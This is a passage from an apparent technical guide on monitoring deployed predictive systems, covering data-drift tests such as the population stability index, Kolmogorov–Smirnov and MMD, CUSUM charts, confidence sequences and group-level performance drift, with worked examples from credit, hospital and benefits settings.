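The forces had a legitimate complaint, because losing correct leads can leave crimes unsolved. But the share of searches that return a match is a poor basis for approving a threshold, because it counts right and wrong matches alike. Police could raise it to 100% by removing the threshold.

Before choosing a threshold, police chiefs could have required the algorithm to find the right person at least 90% of the time in every group, with a false positive identification rate of at most 2% in each. Of the five thresholds in NPL's table, only 0.85 would have met both requirements on the measured rates. At that threshold, the algorithm found the right person at least 95.3% of the time in every group, and the highest false positive identification rate was 1.2%. At 0.8 and below, more than 2% of searches for Black women returned the wrong person,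 and at 0.9 the algorithm found only 83% of Black men.

Perhaps no setting would have met both limits with the poorer images and larger database used in real searches. In that case, the chiefs could have restricted searches to clearer images or replaced the algorithm sooner. If they still wanted the lower threshold, they would have had to approve an exception and state how many more false candidates they were accepting, and in which groups.

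## Which tests show that the incoming data have changed?

The best way to notice that a system has got worse is to compare its outputs with true outcomes, but outcomes can arrive late. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that a bank may wait 12 months to learn which new borrowers defaulted. Inputs are available immediately, so evaluators can compare recent inputs with a reference sample, such as the data used to approve the system, and investigate if the two differ by more than chance would explain.

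The choice of reference data affects what drift tests find. Suppose one group's share of applicants rises by one percentage point a month, from 20% to 44% over two years. A lender that compares each month with the previous one may never notice the trend, but comparing each month with the original data would show the whole change. A fixed reference should cover a full year, or the tests will raise alarms over normal seasonal changes.

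### The population stability index

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into bins, such as income bands or ranges of the model's score, and compare each bin's share in the reference sample with its recent share:

PSI = sum over all bins of (recent share − reference share) × ln(recent share ÷ reference share)

Here is the calculation for a lender with three income bands:

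| Income | Reference | Recent | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, a value below 0.1 needs no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the model needs rebuilding. The lender's 0.063 is below the first threshold. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace both thresholds to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis. They criticise them as arbitrary because Lewis did not derive them from a defined amount of change or adjust them for sample size.

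Sample size matters because chance alone makes the index positive. If the population has not changed, the number of recent cases multiplied by the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bins. The table shows the values that chance would exceed only 5% of the time.

| Recent cases | 3 bins | 10 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
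| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| 100,000 | 0.00006 | 0.00017 |

With 100 applicants, the lender's value of 0.063 is barely distinguishable from chance. With 1,000, it is about ten times the chance limit, so the change is almost certainly real.

The usual thresholds therefore cause false alarms in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers in ten bins with no change in the population, and the index still reached 0.25 in 24% of runs. In large samples, false alarms almost never happen. In *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) ran a million simulations at each of several sample sizes from 1,000 upwards, and the index never reached 0.1 by chance. But the index can also stay below 0.1 when the population has changed.

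The choice of bins can also hide a change. In an example from du Pisanie and Visagie, ten bins each start with 10% of customers, and their shares then alternate between 5% and 15%. The index is 0.275, high enough to warrant a new model. If the bank merges neighbouring bins in pairs, each of the five new bins has 20% before and after, and the index is zero. An empty bin, by contrast, makes the index infinite.

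Neither customary line is based on the acceptance threshold. In the earlier screening example, the tool fails its 85% minimum once group B makes up more than about 32% of the people with the disease. If the disease is equally common in both groups, the tool therefore fails when group B grows from 20% to 33% of visitors, but the index is only 0.088, below both lines. Evaluators could instead work out the largest change that the acceptance threshold allows and test whether the actual change exceeds it. The replacement that Potgieter and colleagues propose would suit this approach, because the bank decides how far any bin's share may move, and the alarm line then depends on that tolerance, the sample size and the number of bins.

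### Tests for one variable and for many

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of one numerical variable in two samples, without grouping its values into bins. If 40% of past applicants and 52% of recent ones are under 35, the gap at that age is 12 percentage points. The test statistic is the largest gap at any age. With 1,000 people in each sample and no change in the underlying distribution, the largest gap exceeds about six points only 5% of the time.

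In very large samples, the test reacts to trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, the p-value is 0.15%, although few bankers would care about the difference. The test also needs values with a natural order, so it suits age better than whether a customer uses a branch, the phone or the website.

Both methods examine one variable at a time, so they miss changes in how variables combine. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are over 65 and half of its X-rays come from a portable machine. Last year the hospital used the portable machine only for the older patients, and this year it uses it only for the younger ones. Neither the ages nor the share of portable X-rays has changed, but the hospital now has portable X-rays of younger patients and non-portable X-rays of older ones, and the reference data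 include neither.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change. It starts from a measure of similarity between two cases, which is close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are very different. Then

MMD² = average similarity of two reference cases + average similarity of two recent cases − 2 × average similarity of a reference case and a recent case

If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. To check whether chance could explain this, evaluators mix all the cases, split them at random into two sets, and repeat the calculation hundreds of times. They raise an alarm if the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. The standard calculation compares every pair of cases, so it becomes slow with large samples. The test is also less able to detect a change when each case has thousands of variables, as an image does, so researchers usually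 compress images into shorter lists of numbers first.

Another method is to train a classifier to tell reference cases from recent ones. Evaluators train it on half of each sample and test it on the other half. If the two samples are equal in size and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy above about 53% would be unlikely by chance. The classifier also ranks the recent cases by how much they differ from the reference data, so an expert can examine the most different ones first.

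Evaluators can also compare the model's outputs instead of its inputs, for example by applying the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to its risk scores. This works well for detecting prevalence shift, because the share of patients with high scores changes too. It also requires no extra model or access to the original images.

| Test | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | Changes in the shares of one variable's bins | Changes within a bin or in how variables combine |
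| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Changes in one numerical variable | Changes in how variables combine |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Changes in one variable or a combination | Weak changes among many irrelevant variables |
| Classifier for old and new data | Changes in one variable or a combination | Many changes in small samples |
| Test on the model's outputs | Changes that alter the overall mix of scores | Changes in the inputs that leave that mix the same |

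### How many cases the tests need

*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), was the first broad comparison of these methods on images. They took two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects, and altered the new data in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. They also varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected. The table shows how often four of the methods detected a change, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

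| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on each pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier for old and new data | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on the model's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The output test did best overall with 100 or more images, but it missed a fifth of the changes even with 10,000. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments for three of the original methods, including Kolmogorov–Smirnov and MMD, and their results were within three to five percentage points of the published figures on average.

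Hospital data give a better idea of how long detection takes. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 in a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They applied MMD to compressed images, to a model's predictions of 14 findings, and to both combined. In one experiment, they added X-rays of men to the recent sample. With 500 images in each sample, the combined test never came close to raising an alarm. With 4,000, it raised one only when the added X-rays made up 40% of the recent sample. A large hospital system may take 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small clinic may need months.

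Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients. The same test detected a change when added patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the recent sample, but added patients aged 65 and over had to make up 30%. This may partly be because young patients were rare, so adding 5% nearly doubled their share. But the tests also detected added inpatients more easily than added outpatients, even though inpatients were the largest class of patient and outpatients a small one. Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern. Evaluators therefore need to test a monitor on each group that matters before relying on it.

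Tests can miss changes even in a huge dataset. Pullu and colleagues took a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, added an artificial outcome to each row, and altered some of the outcomes. When the alterations were strong, a fast version of MMD that compared inputs and outcomes together flagged 80.4% of the altered blocks of data and 3.2% of the unaltered ones. It could not reliably detect alterations to fewer than 0.6% of the outcomes.

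### When alarms and performance disagree

A detected change in the data may or may not affect the model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and gave it photographs taken from the other side. The tests detected the change, but the model's accuracy did not fall.

The arrival of COVID-19 is harder to interpret. Kore and colleagues compared samples of 500 X-rays from different months, and the combined test on images and outputs detected the first wave after a delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over its 14 findings, barely changed. The researchers conclude that performance figures are a poor way to detect changes in the data. But COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so a stable AUROC could not show whether the model handled the new disease safely. The labels also came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and the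 software's accuracy could have changed too.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separated detection from harm more cleanly. The last layer of the chest X-ray models they studied multiplies 1,024 internal numbers by fixed weights to produce the outputs. Some changes to these numbers cancel out in that step. The researchers made six such changes, which left every output the same apart from rounding error. MMD raised an alarm all six times when applied to the internal numbers, but never when applied to the outputs.

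They then altered real X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast. The test on internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%. They measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). The change in the model's average predicted probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score worsened. The more sensitive tests on internal numbers predicted this no better than assuming the average harm every time.

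However, one of the tests on internal numbers was the best guide to loss of AUROC. Evaluators should therefore choose what to monitor based on the measure used in their acceptance threshold. The two main models had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the study's own minimum of 0.75, so the harm results are limited evidence about good models. Two other models, with AUROCs of about 0.77, showed the same contrast between internal numbers and outputs.

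Input changes can also accompany a drop in model performance. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They applied MMD to the model's outputs. They found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. They did find a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease dropped by 0.12.

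Concept shift causes the opposite failure, in which accuracy falls but no input test raises an alarm. du Pisanie and Visagie describe a recession in which the same kinds of people apply for loans but more of them default. Suppose a lender's model gives each of 1,000 applicants a 5% risk of default, and 100 of them default instead of the expected 50. If the applicants' incomes, ages and debts are distributed as before, no test in this section will detect the change, however large the sample.

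*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives fraud as another example, because criminals can change their methods while their transactions still look ordinary. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reproduced the problem by altering the relation between one input and the outcome. The model's positive predictive value fell substantially, but three kinds of monitor, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, did not reliably raise an alarm.

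Adding true outcomes to the comparison makes concept shift detectable. Pullu and colleagues used 20 artificial data streams in which only the relation between inputs and outcome changed. MMD detected every change when it compared inputs and outcomes together. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each variable separately missed every change in two of the five families of streams, even with outcomes included. Comparing performance with the acceptance threshold also requires true outcomes.

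Input tests are still useful for deciding when to pay for new labels, although Leest and colleagues describe the link between drift measures and actual loss of performance as weak. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring disagreement between models instead, to avoid alarms about harmless changes. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, the FDA asked the public in 2025 how to detect changes in inputs and outputs and what should trigger a closer assessment.

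### Changes confined to a small group

A test on everyone's data can miss a large change in a small group. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 scans a month, 50 of them on its older machine. At first, 50% of scans from every machine are dark, 30% medium and 20% bright. After a faulty repair, the older machine's scans are 10% dark, 30% medium and 60% bright.

| | Dark | Medium | Bright | Index | Chance limit (5%) |
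|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older machine, 50 scans | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| All machines, 1,000 scans | 48% | 30% | 22% | 0.003 | 0.006 |

The older machine's index is nine times its chance limit, but the pooled index is below its own limit. For a change like this, the pooled index is roughly the group's index multiplied by the square of the group's share of the data. The older machine supplies a twentieth of the scans, so the pooled index is about 1/400 of the machine's own.

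Rabanser and colleagues measured the same effect. With 100 new images, the output test detected 64% of changes that affected every image and 25% of those that affected one image in ten. Comparing data over a long period can also dilute a change. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the pandemic months as a whole with earlier data, but they found one in April 2020 when they used 14-day windows.

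Testing each group separately solves the dilution problem but produces more false alarms. If the clinic tests ten variables in each of 20 groups every month at the 5% level, it can expect ten false alarms a month when nothing has changed, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

A Bonferroni correction for 200 tests would prevent nearly all of these false alarms, but it raises the older machine's limit from 0.12 to about 0.33. The faulty repair would still trigger an alarm, but a moderate change with an index of 0.2 would not. If the clinic tests only the model's score in each group, it needs 20 tests instead of 200, and the corrected limit falls to about 0.24. It could also combine three months of scans for small groups, which makes the test more sensitive but delays the alarm. The clinic can use the earlier ranking of groups by harm and plausibility to help decide which ones to test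 monthly.

### Checks for broken data pipelines

Before testing for a change in the population, evaluators should make sure that the data are correct. Leest and colleagues distinguish missing, outdated and inconsistent data. Simple rules can detect many such faults, often from a single record:

| Check | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Share of missing values | A failed link between two tables leaves the income field empty |
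| Age of the data | The benefits register has not updated for three weeks |
| Agreement between fields | A child's record shows a retirement pension |
| Range and units | A new clinic enters weights in pounds instead of kilograms |
| Known categories | A hospital starts using a diagnosis code that the model has never met |
| Number of records | One site sends half its usual number of scans |

Statistical shift tests cannot replace these rules. If a data feed keeps supplying last month's values, the overall distribution looks normal, but the model uses outdated information about each person. If a fault attaches records to the wrong people, every variable can keep the same distribution. To find such faults, evaluators can trace a small sample of cases back to the original records.

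The size of a data fault is also a poor guide to how much it harms a model. Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of columns may have little effect, while a short delay in one important field can do serious harm.

A variable can change meaning even when the data pipeline works correctly. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for its advertising, every potential customer gains an enquiry. The model then rates people as riskier although nothing about them has changed. A shift test would probably raise an alarm, but it couldn't distinguish this from a real increase in people seeking credit, so someone would have to find out where the enquiries came from.

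Evaluators should remove record numbers and dates before running a shift test, because these differ between old and new data even when the population is the same. In the Trendyol data, the separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests raised an alarm for every block, including the unaltered ones. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to columns that behave like identification numbers, combined with the way they had sampled the rows. After removing such columns, evaluators can repeatedly compare two samples from a period when nothing changed. If the test still raises an alarm much more than 5% of the time, the data or the test is faulty.

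## Which tests show that performance has fallen below the threshold?

Once true outcomes arrive, evaluators can measure performance in use and compare it with the acceptance threshold. Suppose a clinic uses a tool that missed 10% of people with a disease when the domain authority approved it. The acceptance threshold is 85% sensitivity, which allows the tool to miss at most 15%. The clinic sees about ten people with the disease each week and learns of every one. It wants to know soon if the tool gets worse, but ordinary statistical tests are designed to be run once, and the clinic will be checking for years.

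### Why weekly retesting causes false alarms

Suppose the miss rate stays at 10%, and each week the clinic applies a test that has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a change. If it tests each week's cases separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 weeks is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If it tests all the cases since launch each time, the chance grows more slowly because the tests share most of their data, but it still reaches about 32% after 50 tests. With either method, a false alarm would be certain if the clinic never stopped testing.

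Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated 1,000 sequences of up to 1,000 observations to test an ordinary confidence bound designed to have a 10% error rate. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, but quickly exceeded 10% when they checked it after every new observation.

A Bonferroni correction needs a fixed number of tests, and the clinic doesn't know how many it will run. It could give the first test half of the 5%, the second a quarter, and so on, but the tenth would get only 0.005% and could hardly ever raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried a split that shrinks more slowly. It worked better, but its bounds were still wider than those of methods designed for continuous checking.

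### The cumulative sum chart

Factories have used the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, since the 1950s to notice when a machine starts producing more faulty parts. Hospitals use it to monitor surgery. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, here miss rates of 10% and 20%. Each new case then changes a running score, using the formula in Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*:

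new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + *W*)

For a miss, *W* = ln(20% ÷ 10%) = 0.693. For a hit, *W* = ln(80% ÷ 90%) = −0.118. A miss counts for more because it is twice as likely at the unacceptable rate, while a hit is only slightly less likely. Here is the score for ten people with the disease:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
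| Result | Hit | Hit | Miss | Hit | Hit | Miss | Miss | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 1.84 | 1.73 | 2.42 | 3.11 |

The chart raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen height. With a height of 2, that happens at the ninth case, and with a height of 3 at the tenth.

The floor at zero limits how much a run of hits can offset later misses. Without it, 100 hits in a row would lower the score by 11.8, and it would take 17 straight misses to bring the score back up. Cordier and colleagues warn that good runs can hide bad ones on simpler charts without a floor.

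A greater height means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. For this chart, the average figures are approximately:

| Alarm height | Cases between false alarms, if the tool misses 10% | Cases until an alarm, if it misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 32 |
| 3 | 630 | 53 |
| 4 | 1,900 | 75 |

At ten cases a week, a height of 3 gives a false alarm about every 14 months and detects a doubled miss rate in about five weeks. Raising the height to 4 would remove two thirds of the false alarms, but the clinic would need 22 more cases to notice a real failure. At an excess miss rate of 10%, the tool would miss about two more people in that time. Weighing false alarms against missed people is easier for the domain authority than choosing a height in the abstract.

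The two rates also need to suit the acceptance threshold. With rates of 10% and 20%, the score tends to rise once the true miss rate exceeds about 14.5%, close to the 15% that the threshold allows. A chart set for 5% and 10% would raise an alarm for a tool that still met the threshold.

In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues at the FDA and several universities tested the chart on AI performance, using a version that tracks a daily figure instead of single cases. In one simulation, average performance fell from 0.86 to 0.83, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.05. Raising the alarm height from 4 to 5 standard deviations lengthened the average delay in detecting the drop from 26.5 to 37.2 days and the time between false alarms from 404 to 1,251 days.

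They also ran a breast cancer model on 100 cancer-free mammogram exams a day, then started applying a noise-removing filter to the images. The model's specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, and a chart with a height of 5 detected the change within about four days. They monitored specificity because the collection had too few cancers to monitor sensitivity. This limits what the result shows about safety, since a filter that makes healthy tissue look cleaner could also hide small tumours. A clinic can measure specificity every day, but may need months to see enough cancers to chart sensitivity.

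To set up a chart, users must also guess how far performance will drop. When Prathapan and colleagues set the chart in their simulation for a much larger drop than the real one, the average detection delay with a height of 4 rose from 26.5 to 184 days. Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022) point out in *CGR-CUSUM* that a wrong guess can also cause false alerts. This type of chart also needs an initial period of stable performance, so that users can measure the normal average and variation. *AIM-CU*, a free tool from the FDA research division DIDSR, chooses the settings based on an acceptable false alarm rate and estimates the delay. The FDA states that using it brings no advantage in regulatory decisions.

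Surgical charts often adjust for risk, so that a death counts for less if the patient was very ill. This is fair to a surgeon who takes difficult cases, but it can hide a fall below an acceptance threshold. In the earlier screening example, a chart adjusted for group B's higher miss rate would not have signaled a problem as that group grew and the tool fell below its 85% minimum.

### Bounds that stay valid at every check

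A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm, even if the tool performs well. A confidence sequence gives a stronger guarantee, because it produces a confidence interval after each new case, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The clinic can therefore check the intervals as often as it likes, and act on any of them, without weakening that guarantee.

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets that the tool misses more than 15% of cases. The gambler starts with £1 and stakes a fixed fraction of the current total on each case. With a moderate stake, a miss multiplies the money by 1.425 and a hit multiplies it by 0.925. If the true miss rate is exactly 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.425 + 0.85 × 0.925 = 1, so the gambler expects to break even. At a lower miss rate, the gambler expects to lose.

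If the tool's miss rate is no more than 15%, the gambler therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. An alarm set at £20 has the same limit on its chance of ever being false, even if the clinic checks after every case for ten years. If the miss rate rises to 25%, the money grows by about 3% per case and reaches £20 after about 100 cases. At a miss rate of 20%, it takes about 350 cases. The CUSUM chart with a height of 3 needed only 53 cases to detect a rate of 20%, but it also gave a false alarm every 630 cases.

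To get a lower bound on the miss rate, evaluators run the same bet against every possible rate. The bound is the lowest rate against which the gambler has not yet reached £20.

### Alarming only when the loss exceeds a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. They call the average error a model's risk, and their rule raises an alarm when

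lower bound on risk in use > upper bound on original risk + tolerance

The tolerance is the increase in errors that the parties agreed in advance to accept. The original test has a fixed size, so an ordinary confidence bound is enough for the risk it measured. The risk in use needs a confidence sequence, because the monitor checks it repeatedly. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

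In one experiment, researchers gave a model distorted images of handwritten digits and set a tolerance of ten percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzag lines over them did not consistently harm performance enough to trigger an alarm. Moving the digits within the image did, although this is arguably the distortion that would least affect a person's ability to read them.

A weakness of this rule is that it sets a more lenient alarm level for suppliers that tested fewer people. Suppose the tool missed 10% of cases in the original test and the tolerance is five percentage points. If the test included 1,000 people with the disease, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 12%, and adding the tolerance sets the alarm level at 17%. If it included only 100, the upper bound is about 17% and the alarm level is 22%.

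Podkopaev and Ramdas note that users can replace the right-hand side with a fixed limit, such as an accuracy of 80%. A fixed limit is better for a system with an approved minimum. The clinic's alarm would then sound when the lower bound on the miss rate exceeds 15%, whatever the size of the original test.

### When a good record hides a recent failure

If performance keeps changing, their method tracks the average risk since launch, so a long good record can dilute a recent failure. Suppose the tool misses 10% of its first 1,000 cases and 25% after that. The average reaches 15% only after 500 more cases, which takes almost a year at ten cases a week. The lower bound takes even longer to reach 15%.

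If the clinic instead looked only at its latest 200 cases, the average would pass 15% after about 67 cases at the new rate. But an estimate from 200 cases has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so the clinic would have to wait longer for proof or accept more false alarms.

Another solution is to start a new test every week while the old ones continue, and raise an alarm when any test signals a failure. A test that started just before the failure has few earlier good results to offset the bad ones. However, this approach gives a weaker guarantee. If each test has a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 weeks, but one will come eventually. A CUSUM chart works in a similar way, since it effectively starts again whenever its score returns to zero.

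Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the current risk, rather than the average since launch, is above a fixed limit. They make no assumption about whether the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them has changed, or whether the change was sudden or gradual. Their method is a version of the bet above in which the stake depends on past results. The gambler stakes nothing, and so loses nothing, while the error rate looks acceptable, then stakes more as the rate rises above the limit.

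They tried this on images with a gradually increasing share of an unfamiliar kind, on satellite pictures taken over 16 years, and on data from a ship's turbine as it wore out. The limit on errors was 10%. An alarm based on the plain average since launch, with no allowance for chance, often sounded too early. The betting method kept false alarms within its 10% allowance and usually had the shortest delay of the methods that did so. It reacted more slowly to later shifts because the stake depends on past results. Basing the stake only on recent results shortened the delay but made false alarms more likely.

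All these methods detect worse failures sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a method whose expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in risk. A tool that suddenly misses half its cases will trigger an alarm within days or weeks, but a drift from missing 15% of cases to missing 16% may go unnoticed for years.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

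Labels can be expensive, for example if two radiologists have to read every scan again. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number needed by letting a second model guess the missing labels. They then use the true labels to correct for the second model's mistakes:

estimated error rate = apparent error rate on unlabelled cases + (true error rate − apparent error rate) on labelled cases

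The apparent error rate is how often the monitored model disagrees with the second model. Suppose the two disagree on 8% of 300 unlabelled cases and 10% of 20 labelled cases, and the monitored model is wrong on 15% of the labelled cases. The estimated error rate is 8% + (15% − 10%) = 13%. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, a confidence sequence for this estimate replaces the one based on labels alone.

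The correction makes the estimate right on average, however bad the second model is. But it works only if every period has at least one true label and the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases arriving at the same time. If a hospital labelled only suspicious scans, the correction would reflect the second model's mistakes on those scans rather than on all scans. The method also tracks the average since launch, so a long good record still delays the detection of a recent decline.

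Each step of the experiments supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled cases. The true risk rose above the limit partway through, and the researchers recorded when each method detected this.

| | Limit passed at step | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with predictions too | Cut in delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | 600 | About 800 | About 760 | 20% |
| Language model facing harder questions | 280 | About 530 | About 500 | 12% |

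This therefore saved 30 to 40 labels per detected failure. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm in the image test. The experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a hospital that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm with either method.

The alarm came sooner with a better second model. For the language model, the average alarm came at step 450 with predictions from GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with predictions from a small open model. If the second model was poor and the monitor relied on it fully, the alarm could come later than with labels alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore use past data to adjust the weight on the predictions. With a poor second model, the adjusted version did about as well as labels alone.

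### Monitoring calibration

The simplest way to check calibration is to divide the number of events that occurred by the number the tool predicted. In the earlier lending example, where there were twice as many defaults as expected, the ratio was 2. The ratio can be 1 even when the tool overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones, so evaluators need to check different levels of risk separately.

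Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used a method that continuously checks predicted risk against observed risk. It keeps a curve that links the two and adjusts the curve slightly with each new outcome. A drift detector tracks the distance between the predictions and the curve, and raises an alarm only if that distance grows. The detector also identifies which recent cases reflect the current pattern, so the team can use them to correct the model.

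### When one group's performance drifts

An overall monitor, like an overall test, can miss a failure in a small group. If group B makes up a fifth of the clinic's cases and its miss rate rises from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 14%, which is still within the 15% limit. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses the term "fairness drift" for performance that changes differently across subpopulations.

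Davis and colleagues looked for fairness drift in 1,739,666 operations on US veterans. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They measured performance by race and by sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023, both for the original models and for copies that they recalibrated whenever a monitor detected worse calibration in the whole population.

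The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but more for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them. The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three original models. Recalibration returned this gap to near its original size in the readmission model, reduced its growth in the death model, and had no effect on it in the pneumonia model.

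The pneumonia model shows why monitoring only the gap in calibration between groups can mislead. In the original model, calibration stayed stable for women and got worse for men, so the gap narrowed. Monitoring only the gap would have made this look like an improvement. Recalibration then improved the model more for men than for women, and in later years the gap was larger than in the original model, even though risk estimates for men had become more accurate. A monitor that compares each group with its own minimum raises an alarm when men's calibration deteriorates, but not when it recovers.

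The study was exploratory and did not correct for its many comparisons, so individual trends could be due to chance. Despite its size, it also had limited data, with about 390 deaths a quarter. Women had 9% of the operations and a lower death rate than men, so they accounted for fewer than about 36 of those deaths. For race, the researchers could compare only Black and white patients.

Keeping separate charts for each group increases the total number of false alarms. If each person counts towards four charts (sex, age band, site and scanner), the clinic's 500 cases a year produce 2,000 chart entries. An alarm height of 3 then gives about three false alarms a year, and a height of 4 gives about one. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends methods that control false alarms across many monitors.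 It also cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

With the betting method, the number of cases needed per group rises fairly slowly as more groups are tested. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, the gambler has to reach £400 instead of £20. Because the money grows by a percentage each time, this takes only twice as many cases, about 200 instead of 100 at a miss rate of 25%. But a group with 40 cases a year would still take five years to reach 200.

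A clinic should also be careful about copying another site's alarm height. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran CUSUM charts on the gap in error rates between groups, using simulated patients. False alarms and missed shifts depended much more on the random sample of patients than on the disease, so a height that suited one sample did not suit another. Because the patients were simulated, the size of the problem in real clinics is unknown, but a site can easily test a height on its own past cases.

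### Spending scarce labels on small groups

If someone has to check each case by hand, a simple random sample will contain very few cases from small groups. Suppose a benefits agency can review 200 decisions a month, and its three offices handle 80%, 15% and 5% of claims. A chart with a height of 3 monitors each office for an increase in wrong decisions from 10% to 20%, and needs about 53 reviews to detect that increase.

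| Reviews a month in offices A, B and C | Delay in A | Delay in B | Delay in C | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion: 160, 30, 10 | 0.3 months | 1.8 months | 5.3 months | 2.1 points |
| At least 50 each: 100, 50, 50 | 0.5 months | 1.1 months | 1.1 months | 2.5 points |
| Equal: 67, 67, 66 | 0.8 months | 0.8 months | 0.8 months | 3.0 points |

A minimum of 50 reviews per office cuts the longest delay from over five months to about one month and makes the overall figure only slightly less certain. The agency has to weight each office by its share of claims when it calculates the overall figure. If it pooled the reviews without weighting, office C would count five times as much as it should. If there are too many groups to give each one a minimum, the agency can use the earlier ranking by harm and plausibility to choose which ones get it.

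The agency should choose cases at random within each group. If it reviewed only appealed decisions, it would mostly see errors made against people who know how to appeal.

Sensitivity is harder to monitor than the overall share of wrong decisions, because at 5% prevalence a random sample of 100 people includes only about five with the disease. Missed cases are more common among people who scored just below the cut-off, so evaluators can review those people at a higher rate and give each one less weight. If they review one in two people just below the cut-off and one in 50 of the rest, each person reviewed counts as two people in the first group and as 50 in the second. They still need to review some people with the lowest scores, because the tool may be missing an unusual form of the disease there.

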